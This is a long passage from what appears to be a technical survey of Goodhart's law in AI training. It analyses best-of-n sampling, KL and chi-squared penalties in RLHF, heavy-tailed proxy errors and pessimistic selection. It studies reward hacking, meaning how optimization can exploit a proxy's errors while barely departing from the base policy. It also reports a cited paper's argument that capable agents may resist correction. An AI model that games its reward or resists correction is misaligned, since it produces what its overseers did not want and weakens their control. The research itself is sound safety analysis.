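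In their model, the state of the world consists of several features, all of which people value. The features share a limited budget, so more of any one leaves less for the others. If the proxy counts only some of the features, a strong optimizer reduces all the others to their minimum. Under a further condition, such as diminishing returns to each feature, people end up worse off than when they started.

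Suppose a budget of 12 is split between two features, a and b. The goal is √a + √b, but the proxy is √a alone. An even split gives a goal value of 4.9. The optimizer puts everything into a, which raises the proxy from 2.4 to 3.5 and lowers the goal to 3.5. In the notation of the additive model, the error is −√b, which always lies between about −3.5 and 0, so the result does not depend on the error's tail. The goal falls because the optimizer raises the proxy by taking budget from b, which the proxy leaves out.

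One critic objected that the central result follows almost directly from the budget assumption. If improving one feature always makes another worse, then no change can improve several features without a tradeoff, and in the real world many changes do. Another critic regarded the model as a useful metaphor, since it assumes a setting in which Goodhart's law must apply instead of asking when it does. The omitted feature may also help to produce the measured one. A company that maximizes output has some reason to keep its workers healthy, though perhaps not as healthy as they would like. The first critic was more interested in a second result, that the outcome can be fairly good if optimization is gradual and people can keep changing which features the proxy counts.

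El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a different omission, in which the proxy doesn't correctly account for how an algorithm will change its user. A recommender system suggests content, represented by a number, and the user says only whether a higher or lower number would be better. The user's taste starts at 0.2 and drifts towards the content the system has already shown. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction over 100 rounds, calculated as if taste drifts slowly, when it actually drifts much faster.

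El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for how far the system moves after each response. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the best setting had a goal value of 56,539. This is one artificial example, and they do not present it as compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that the top choice by proxy can be very bad despite a fairly high correlation when the error is a fixed property of each option and not random noise.

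### How much of the case for a limit rests on independence?

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, published in October 2025, uses the mathematics of Goodhart's law to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. It starts from two sources of error. A trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because its capacity, data and computing time are limited, and the objective never captures everything the developers want. The paper argues that under strong optimization, these errors together will probably produce the strong form of Goodhart's law, and that nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin. It also argues that the harm could include an irreversible loss of human control, because capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goals are.

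The step from an imperfect proxy to probable harm depends on the error being independent of the goal, but the two gaps and the claim about how capable agents behave do not. According to the paper, avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely for complex human preferences because the error can grow in so many directions. This comparison of tails comes mainly from theorems about independent errors.

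The stated requirement is wrong even for independent errors. If the goal is standard normal and the error is normal with ten times the standard deviation, the error has a much thicker tail, but the expected goal still rises without limit as selection gets stronger. When a thick tail does spoil selection, independence guarantees that the average goal among the selected options never falls below its starting value. Under those assumptions, too much optimization loses the gain but cannot produce a system that works against its developers.

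For harm of that kind, *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites the construction in which the expected goal goes to minus infinity. That construction requires errors that depend on the goal, whereas the paper's test for danger comes from the case where they are independent. When errors can depend on the goal, comparing the overall tails is not enough to tell whether strong optimization will lead to good or bad options. Normal errors can lead to the worst options, as in the simulations by Gui and colleagues, and heavy-tailed errors can lead to the best ones, for example if the tail in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction is made heaviest for the best options instead of the worst. The result depends on which options have the most extreme errors, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* offers no direct evidence about that.

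Optimizers can also cause harm by sacrificing whatever the proxy omits. This can happen even when the error and the goal are not independent, but only if the omitted features conflict with the measured ones, as they do in the fixed-budget model. Such conflicts are plausible for a powerful system that competes with people for resources, but they are an assumption about the world that the theorems about tails do not establish.

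The claim that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes dangerous is better supported, and it is stronger when the error depends on the goal. In several of these constructions, the proxy performs well on ordinary and even moderately selected options before it fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* goes too far in treating the error's tail as completely unknowable because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. People can still judge individual outcomes and compare those judgments with the proxy. But they can do so only for outcomes they can evaluate, and the errors that matter most may occur in outcomes they can't, as with the manipulative research proposals.

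Not knowing where a danger point lies also doesn't establish that one exists, so the case for a limit is best understood as a case for caution. If the harm might be irreversible and tests cannot rule it out, stopping early may be worth the lost benefits. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. Neither proposal includes a size for the margin or a safe level of capacity, and we cannot derive those numbers from the theory without evidence about how the errors vary with the goal.

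## Choosing the best of n samples

As n grows in best-of-n sampling, the selected sample's proxy score moves further into the tail, so the expected value of the true goal approaches the limits described in the previous sections. But people usually stop at a few dozen or a few hundred samples, and the expected value can peak and begin to fall long before it reaches its limit.

### One curve determines the result

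Let u be an option's rank by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average goal value of options at that rank. (The letter Q stood for the base policy earlier; here it is this *rank curve*.) An option with rank u wins if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). One draw therefore contributes the average of Q(u)·u^(n−1) to the expected goal. All n draws contribute equally, so

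expected goal = ∫ Q(u) × n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) built their analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* on this form, and Gui and colleagues credit them for it. With n = 64, only 4% of the weight lies below the 95th percentile, and 47% lies above the 99th.

The formula depends only on the samples' ranks, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, such as one that squashes them into a fixed range, leaves best-of-n unchanged. A heavy tail in the scores is harmless if the best options still rank highest.

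If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chosen sample's expected goal value is ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This maximum is about 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 ln n) as an upper limit.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample. A new draw changes the result only if it outranks the current winner, and the goal then changes by the difference in Q between the two ranks. The chance that the current winner is below rank u and the new draw is above it is u^n × (1 − u). The expected change in the goal is therefore the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by that chance. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of a 65th sample depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile.

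### How often the expected goal can change direction

Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded goal, the expected goal either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall ("reward hacking"), a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking") and steady decline. At a turning point, n satisfies

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

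The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it, so a small increase in n moves weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones. The average goal reaches its turning point at the n where this shift leaves it unchanged. At n = 64, the boundary between the lower and higher ranks is the 98.4th percentile.

The single-turn result is too general, because the expected goal can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose the true goal is 1 for options between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99.99th, and 0 for all others. Its expected value is then 0.49 for n = 1, 0.93 for n = 6, 0.06 for n = 500 and almost 1 for n = 100,000. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

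Gui and colleagues proved a correct version, in which the expected goal changes direction no more often than Q does. In the example, Q rises, falls and rises again, and so does the expected goal. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected goal changes direction at most once, and Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion is correct.

The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. If the rank curve Q has one peak, all its rises are at lower ranks than all its falls. Increasing n therefore reduces the weight u^n × (1 − u) by a larger factor on the rises than on the falls. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger n, so if one more sample does not help, no later sample will.

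This theorem extends the earlier results on single scores to best-of-n. With independent log-concave errors, such as normal or Laplace errors, Q never decreases, so the expected goal never decreases as n increases.

The expected goal averaged over many questions can fall and then recover as n grows, even if it changes direction only once for each question. This can happen when the rank curve peaks at a low rank for easy questions and at a high rank for hard ones, because the average of these curves may have two peaks.

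Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for telling the four shapes apart from the slope of Q at its two ends. The slope at the top gives the direction in which the expected goal moves for large n, but the direction for small n depends on the whole curve, not just the slope at the bottom. For example, if Q rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at the 20th percentile and then falls in a straight line back to 0, the rule predicts reward hacking with an initial improvement, but the expected goal drops from 0.5 with one sample to 0.4 with two.

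### Defects that stay hidden

Suppose two proxies have identical rank curves except in the top fraction δ. Their results can differ only if the winner comes from that fraction, which requires at least one of the n draws to land there. Gui and colleagues use this to show that the two expected goals differ by at most

(range of the goal) × (1 − (1 − δ)^n),

which is never more than the range times nδ. A defect confined to the top fraction δ therefore has little effect until n is within reach of 1/δ.

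For example, suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy ranks options perfectly, so that Q(u) = u. Now suppose the top 0.1% of ranks go instead to worthless options that the proxy badly overrates.

| n | Expected goal, no defect | Expected goal, worthless top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

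The best n is 31, although the defect dominates the result only when n approaches 1,000. At n = 31, selection has already captured nearly all of the possible gain, so even a 3% chance of drawing a worthless option is enough to make further samples not worthwhile.

A test with a limited number of samples therefore cannot rule out a later decline. If the defect affected only one option in a million, it could change the expected goal at n = 1,000 by no more than 0.1% of the range. Tests of the proxy up to that point would show a nearly perfect curve, but the expected goal would still fall to almost nothing after several million samples.

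### Right answers against wrong answers

Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that are either right or wrong. For such problems, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-n by comparing the highest score among the right answers with the highest score among the wrong ones. Selection succeeds if the right answer's score is higher. If each answer is right with probability p, then n samples contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, so both groups grow with n.

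For small n, whether the highest-scoring sample is right depends on typical scores. A second sample matters only when one of the two is right and the other wrong. Choosing between them at random would succeed half the time, so the second sample helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For large n, the result depends on whether the scores of right or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail.

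Yano and colleagues combine the two comparisons into four phases. When scores are normally distributed, the average score determines the direction at small n, and the standard deviation determines the limit.

| Average score of right answers | Spread of right answers | From n = 1 to n = 2 | Limit of success rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher | larger | improves | 100% | steady improvement |
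| lower | larger | worsens | 100% | falls, then recovers |
| higher | smaller | improves | 0% | rises, then falls |
| lower | smaller | worsens | 0% | steady decline |

Yano and colleagues present the shapes as typical behaviour, but the turn-counting theorem shows that they hold exactly for normally distributed scores. For such scores, the log-odds that an answer is right are a quadratic function of its score, so Q turns at most once, and so does the success rate. A success rate that rises at both the start and the end can't have turned exactly once, so it must have risen throughout.

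The third row is the dangerous one because a small test gives encouraging results. It requires right answers to score higher on average and wrong answers' scores to vary more. This can't happen if the error is independent of the goal, because the scores of right and wrong answers then differ only in their average. It is the simplest case of errors that are larger for bad options, and Yano and colleagues observed it in most of the reward models they measured.

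The success rate can also settle between 0% and 100% if neither tail dominates. Yano and colleagues expect this to be very rare, since with normal scores it happens only if right and wrong answers have identical distributions. With exponential tails, however, the two groups only need to have the same scale, and they always do when the errors are independent and Laplace-distributed. This is why the success rate in the earlier example with Laplace errors levels off at 73%.

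### Estimating where the decline begins

In the rise-and-fall phase, wrong answers start behind but their best score grows faster. Yano and colleagues approximate each group's best score as its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, ignoring the different numbers of right and wrong answers. Setting the two equal gives

n* = exp(gap² / (2 × spread difference²)).

The gap is the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and the spread difference is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. With a gap of 1, n* is about 7 when the spread difference is 0.5 and about 3,000 when it is 0.25. Halving the spread difference quadruples the exponent, so small errors in measuring the spreads cause very large errors in n*.

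Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where the two maxima cross, not as the exact best n. The best n was close to n* in their simulations, but it can be far from it. The exact values below assume a gap of 1, a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers on average.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | n* | Actual best n | Success at the best n | Success at n* |
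|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 64% |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | about 30 | 74% | 63% |

If only one answer in ten is right, the best n in the second example is about 50, still far below 3,000. The odds that an answer is right peak at a score of 2.8 and fall as the score rises further. About one answer in 39 scores above 2.8, so with a few dozen samples, a large share of the winners are in that range. The maxima cross at a much larger n, when wrong answers have fully overcome their initial disadvantage.

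Using n* as a limit on the number of samples has mild consequences in the first example and serious ones in the second. Stopping at 3,000 samples instead of 30 would take a hundred times as much computation and lower the success rate by 11 percentage points.

### How quickly success approaches certainty

Even when the chance of selecting a right answer approaches 1 as n grows, it does so much more slowly with an imperfect proxy than with a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer fails only if none of the n samples is right, which has probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single sample is right. This probability falls exponentially with n. Doubling n squares it, so a failure rate of 1% becomes 0.01%.

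With an imperfect scorer, a right answer also has to beat every wrong one, and the number of wrong answers keeps growing. Suppose the scores are normal and the standard deviation for right answers is k times that for wrong ones, with k above 1. The best right answer scores about k√(2 ln n) standard deviations of the wrong group above that group's average, ignoring the gap between the averages. One wrong answer exceeds this level with a probability of roughly e^(−k² ln n), or n^(−k²). Since there are about n wrong answers, the chance that any of them does is roughly

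n × n^(−k²) = n^(−(k² − 1)).

The failure rate therefore falls like a power of n, apart from smaller factors. For k = 1.5 the power is 1.25, and doubling n cuts failures by a little over half. For k = 1.1 the power is 0.21, and doubling n cuts them by only about 14%. (Yano and colleagues' main formula has 2(k − 1) as the power, because it replaces each maximum with its limiting Gumbel law. Normal maxima approach that law slowly, and the direct calculation in their appendix gives k² − 1.)

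The same reasoning works for power-law scores. If right answers have tail index a and wrong answers have a larger index b, the best right answer scores about n^(1/a), and the failure rate falls like n^(1 − b/a). With a = 2 and b = 4, doubling n halves the failure rate. Heavy-tailed scores are again an advantage here because the right answers have the heavier tail.

If right and wrong answers have equal spreads, as they do with independent normal errors, k is 1 and the power is zero. The failure rate then falls more slowly than any power of n, with leading behaviour exp(−(gap/σ)√(2 ln n)), where σ is the common standard deviation. Gui and colleagues derived the same rate separately. When half the answers are right and the gap equals σ, the failure rate is about 3% at n = 1,000 and 0.6% at n = 1,000,000. A perfect scorer would reach 0.1% with ten samples.

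So normal errors are safe in the sense that more samples never hurt, but the benefit of each additional sample soon becomes very small.

### Simulated declines and an apparent exception

Gui and colleagues tested the theory for different error tails in 162 simulated cases. They combined three distributions of the goal, nine kinds of error and six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, the same correlations they used in their simulations of errors that depend on the goal. They counted a decline only if the fall from the best n to n = 512 was statistically clear.

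In the main group of 54 cases, the goal was uniform with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected goal clearly declined in 24 of them, exactly those in which the error followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations. It never clearly declined with normal or Laplace errors. The expected goal declined in 28 of 54 cases when the goal was either right or wrong, and in 17 when it was normally distributed.

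A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best n rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95, and the loss after that fell from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the best n was 128 and the loss was only 0.02.

Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline for any of the three goal distributions because their power law begins so far out. They too have a power-law tail, so they must eventually return a bounded goal to its original mean. For a Student-t error with scale σ and degrees of freedom a, the decay rate of the density increases up to an error of σ√a and then decreases. If the errors are large relative to the range of the goal, Q therefore starts to fall at a score of around σ√a. The best n is then roughly the number of draws needed to produce one such score, and this number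 does not depend on σ.

| Degrees of freedom | Rough estimate of best n | Simulated result up to n = 512, uniform goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9 | declines at every correlation |
| 6 | 40 | declines at every correlation |
| 10 | 200 | borderline |
| 30 | hundreds of thousands | no decline |

Gui and colleagues checked this estimate against exact calculations for a goal that is right half the time. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the estimates were 4, 11 and 26, and the exact best values were 5, 11 and 22 to 24. Changing the scale from 1 to 3 made little difference. The estimate is too low for very accurate proxies, whose errors are small relative to the range of the goal.

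The return to the mean is also slower when the tail is lighter. For large n, the remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/a), where a is the degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but 0.81 for 30. With 30 degrees of freedom, it would take about 3 × 10³² samples to reach 0.08.

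## Training with a penalty for leaving the base policy

Best-of-n only filters a language model's answers, whereas *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes the model itself. People compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Some engineers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. Engineers hope that a policy this close to the base policy can't raise its score much by exploiting the proxy's errors. Kwa and colleagues showed that it can if the errors are heavy-tailed.

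### A high average score at almost no divergence

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as you like. To construct such a policy, they assume the base policy's average score is 0 and choose a high score t. They multiply the probability of every answer that scores above t by the same factor, so that the total probability of these answers rises from q to p = c/t for some constant c, and shrink all other probabilities slightly to make room.

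The average score rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t has moved from ordinary scores to scores above t. The KL divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The term with 1 − p is negative, so the divergence is less than p ln(p/q). When t > c, this is less than c ln(1/q)/t. With a heavy tail, q shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t and the divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail, ln(1/q) is about t, so the bound stays near c. With a normal tail, the bound grows like ct/2.

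The table shows this construction for scores that follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The last column gives the largest rise in the average score that the same divergence would allow if the scores were standard normal.

| New probability of scoring above t | t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise for a standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
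| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.033 | 0.26 |

In the first row, 999 of every 1,000 answers are ordinary, so someone who read a hundred would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an abnormal one. An abnormal answer would be easier to spot in the logged scores, where a score above 1,000 stands out among scores of one or two.

Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of scores to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proxy scores only the finished text, and each new token extends the text so far, so one can reweight whole texts as above and then calculate the token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. All texts scoring above t become more likely by the same factor, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the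 two distributions of scores. This divergence is also the sum of the divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger than the total.

### What a small divergence does guarantee

The construction says nothing about the goal, since the extreme scores could come from excellent answers. Theorem 2 supplies the missing part. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, and as the divergence goes to zero the average returns to its starting value. One way to see this is to treat the goal V as the score in the penalized problem. The exact solution to that problem implies that, for every s > 0,

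average of V under the new policy ≤ (KL divergence + ln E[e^(sV)]) / s,

where E is the average under the base policy. For a light-tailed V, the right-hand side is finite for some s. For a standard normal V, the best choice of s gives √(2 × KL divergence), which is where the last column of the table comes from.

Together, the theorems give the paper's main corollary. If the goal is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the average proxy score can go to infinity while the divergence goes to zero and the expected goal ends up no higher than under the base policy. The corollary does not require the error to be independent of the goal.

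A small divergence can therefore still protect the goal, even though it doesn't limit how far the proxy rises. The same inequality, applied to −V, shows that a normally distributed goal can't fall by more than √(2 × KL divergence) standard deviations. For a goal with a limited range, Pinsker's inequality limits any change to √(KL divergence/2) times the range, or 8% of the range at 0.013 nats.

This protection disappears if the goal has a heavy lower tail, because Theorem 1 then applies to losses. The first row of the table would describe a policy that causes a loss of more than 1,000 once in every thousand answers, at the same KL divergence of 0.013 nats. A KL penalty is least reliable where rare disasters account for most of the expected harm.

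### Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal

In Theorem 4, which covers the favourable case, Kwa and colleagues state that if the goal and the error are both light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. They omit independence from the statement, though they say elsewhere in the paper that the theorem needs it. The printed proof is also circular, because its last step assumes that the expected goal goes to infinity.

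A short argument repairs most of it. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a constant times e^(U/β), and since U = V + X,

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β).

If V and X are independent under the base policy, they stay independent under the optimal one, and each distribution is tilted separately. The goal V therefore ends up with exactly the distribution it would have had if engineers had trained on V directly with the same β. For any level L, the tilt favours options worth more than L + 1 over those worth less than L by a factor of at least e^(1/β). This factor grows as β is reduced, so the expected value of V eventually passes every level.

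The argument requires the averages of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β) to be finite for every β. Normal and bounded variables meet this condition, but variables with exponential tails do not, even though such tails count as light. Suppose half the answers are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and the errors are Laplace with scale 1. An optimal policy then exists only for β above 1. As β falls towards 1, the divergence goes to infinity, but the share of good answers rises only to e/(1 + e), or 73%. Selection above a threshold reached the same limit with these errors. If V is standard normal instead, its expected value never exceeds 1. Theorem 4 is therefore false as stated, and it needs tails that fall faster than every exponential.

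Even when the theorem holds, error in the proxy reduces the gain in the goal, because some of the divergence goes into raising the error instead. If the goal and error are normally distributed, a divergence of d nats raises the expected goal by ρ√(2d) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, compared with √(2d) for a perfect proxy.

If the error depends on the goal, the tilt no longer splits into two parts. When the errors at goal value v are normal with standard deviation σ(v), the tilt multiplies the weight of options worth v by

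e^(v/β + σ(v)²/(2β²)).

The term with σ(v) grows faster as β shrinks, so training favors the noisiest options, as selection does. In the earlier example, the goal is standard normal and the proxy is exact except for options worth between −3 and −1, whose errors have a variance of 4. With β = 1, the expected goal is 0.70 at a divergence of 0.65 nats. With β = 0.5, it is −0.63 at 8 nats, a smaller divergence than the 10 nats OpenAI's researchers have reached. A strong enough penalty keeps training in the useful range, but we can't tell from β or the divergence where that range ends.

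### Whether training would find these policies

Theorem 1 proves only that policies with huge scores and tiny divergences exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them, since many other policies also score well. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true goal could rise too. In the Student-t example, the base policy produces an answer scoring above 1,000 about once in 900 million tries, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably not sample one early in training.

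They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. In a simple example, a model might adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how large the errors are when it does. Improving ordinary answers uses some of the allowed divergence and raises the score by a limited amount. Exploiting the proxy raises the score much more for the same divergence, so training favors using all the divergence on exploitation and letting quality fall back to where it began.

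A bounded proxy rules out this construction, because no answer can score high enough to make a tiny probability matter. Squashing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order has no effect on best-of-n, which uses only the order, but it greatly changes training with this penalty. Bounding the proxy has a drawback when the true goal is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system, for example, should be rewarded by its profits, and if its designers clip those at some level, the reward no longer reflects how far a gain or loss goes beyond that level. Researchers who train systems on Atari games do clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

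What training does along the way depends on the algorithm as well as on the objective. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied *policy gradient*, the family of methods that most RLHF uses. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the current average. In the simplest version, each answer gets a push equal to its own probability times the gap between its score and the average. Some errors in the proxy then do little damage:

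- An overrated answer that still scores below average usually loses probability anyway.
- Errors on answers that the base policy almost never gives have little effect, because the push is proportional to the answer's probability.

The point about rare answers is compatible with the theorems about tails, in which rare answers cause all the harm, because the assumptions differ. Shang and colleagues limit scores to between −1 and 1, and their guarantee weakens as training continues. If the answers' feature vectors have length 1, the largest permitted probability of the misjudged answers, for a given accuracy, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−10T), where T is the training time. Rare errors are therefore harmless in a short run, but the result does not rule out harm in a long one.

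Some errors in the proxy speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and all others are worth −1, and the base policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. With accurate scores, training first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer and then stalls. By then the best answer has become even rarer, so each update raises its probability only slightly, although it still scores well above the average. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves probability straight to the best answer. The time saved grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer under the base policy. The proof assumes a simplified model with a single question, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

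The same effect appeared when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. In other pairs of constraints, half marks worked better. The theory was less successful at predicting which of 13 reward models would give the best results. A measure of accuracy that ignores harmless errors usually did better than the standard one, but its correlation with the improvement in the goal stayed below 0.4. (A further reward model stood in for the goal.)

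### A penalty that large probability ratios cannot escape

KL divergence takes the average of ln(P/Q), where P/Q is how many times as likely an answer has become. The logarithm makes it cheap to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous factor. The *chi-squared divergence* takes the average of the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = (average of P/Q under the optimized policy) − 1.

In the first row of the Student-t table, answers scoring above 1,000 become about 900,000 times as likely. They contribute 0.001 × 900,000 to χ², making it about 900, while the KL divergence is 0.013.

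Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to prove a guarantee that depends only on the correlation ρ between proxy and goal under the base policy. Measure gains in the proxy and the goal in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ.

The proof uses the remainder U − ρV, where U and V are in standard units. This is the part of the score that the goal doesn't explain. Under the base policy, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − ρ². Under the optimized policy, its mean is the base-policy average of (P/Q − 1) × (U − ρV). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of P/Q − 1 is χ², so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) of the gain in the proxy, and the rest must come from the goal.

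The proof does not assume independence and needs only finite variances, while the corresponding bound for KL divergence needs a light tail. If the ratio itself is capped, a condition weaker than finite variance is enough.

| Limit on the optimized policy | Guarantee | Condition under the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | a limited change in the average | light tail |
| χ² | a change of at most √χ² standard deviations | finite variance |
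| No answer more than R times as likely | the average of any non-negative loss grows at most R-fold | finite mean |

For power-law tails, the χ² guarantee fails when the tail index a is below 2. In the construction for Theorem 1, χ² is about p²/q, which is proportional to t^(a−2). If a is above 2, χ² grows with t, so the penalty becomes prohibitively large at extreme scores. If a is below 2, χ² goes to zero, and a χ² penalty fails in the same way as a KL penalty.

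### The price of the guarantee

The same inequality that limits the error also limits the goal, which can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. If a base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, making it succeed every time takes a χ² of about a million, even though the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats. With that χ² and ρ = 0.9, the formula guarantees a gain only if the proxy rises by more than 436 standard deviations.

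The restriction also matters for milder optimization. Keeping the top fraction q, ranked by the proxy, gives χ² = 1/q − 1. The table compares the guarantee with the true gain when ρ = 0.9 and both variables are normal.

| Options kept | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in goal | True gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
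| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 4% | 24 | 2.15 | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | none | 2.40 |

The guarantee allows for the worst possible error with this correlation, so it no longer ensures a gain when selection is stricter than about the top 4%, although further selection would still help in the normal case. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any correlation, there are problems in which a policy improves both proxy and goal but the formula never guarantees a positive gain. Maximizing the right-hand side of the formula can't make the goal worse than under the base policy, because the base policy scores 0, but it may not improve the goal either.

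They also object to using the usual penalty on systems that take many actions in a row. The penalty used in RLHF compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation, but a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was close to the base policy by this measure, yet it moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, and they recommend penalizing changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two penalties are the same.

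Their experiments support this second recommendation more strongly than the switch to χ². In the insulin simulation, the base policy had a true score of −72.6. The usual penalty left it at −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with χ², while penalizing the situations reached raised it to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ². In the RLHF experiment, the true score was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 after training without a penalty, 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ². The difference between KL and χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Each result with a penalty is for the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and developers could not choose the strength this way without access to the true goal.

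### Pessimistic selection

A χ² penalty also leads to a better way of choosing among samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take a goal and a proxy that both lie in a fixed range and assume that only the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy, E[X²], is known. They compare each method with some better policy, whose *coverage* C is 1 plus its χ² divergence from the base policy. A large C means that the better policy relies on answers that the base policy rarely gives. No method can guarantee a shortfall below

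¼√(C × E[X²]),

however much computation it uses.

Best-of-n generally does worse than this limit. It can make an answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error among its winners is at most n × E[X²]. The loss from errors can therefore be as large as about √(n × E[X²]). A small n limits this loss but may miss the good answers. The best choice of n gives a shortfall proportional to the cube root of E[X²], apart from logarithmic factors. If a better proxy makes the typical error 1,000 times smaller, the limit also becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the bound on best-of-n's shortfall becomes only about 100 times smaller.

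Their alternative draws samples and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, so that the final answer follows approximately the optimal policy under a χ² penalty:

P(y) = Q(y) × max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β).

The cut-off λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below it are never chosen, and the probability of each other answer is multiplied by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, λ is 0.55 and even the highest-scoring answer becomes only 4.5 times as likely, no matter how many samples the method draws. Best-of-1,000 would make it up to 1,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it limits reliance on very high scores, which may be wrong. With the right β, its shortfall is within a constant factor of the limit, and this guarantee does not weaken as the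 number of samples grows.

When β is large enough that no answer falls below the cut-off, the formula makes the probability ratio a linear function of the score, and the expected goal rises by exactly the covariance of U and V divided by β. In this range, training on any proxy that is positively correlated with the goal therefore raises the expected goal, whatever the tail of the error and however the error depends on the goal. With a smaller β, the method discards some answers, and the shape of the error matters again.

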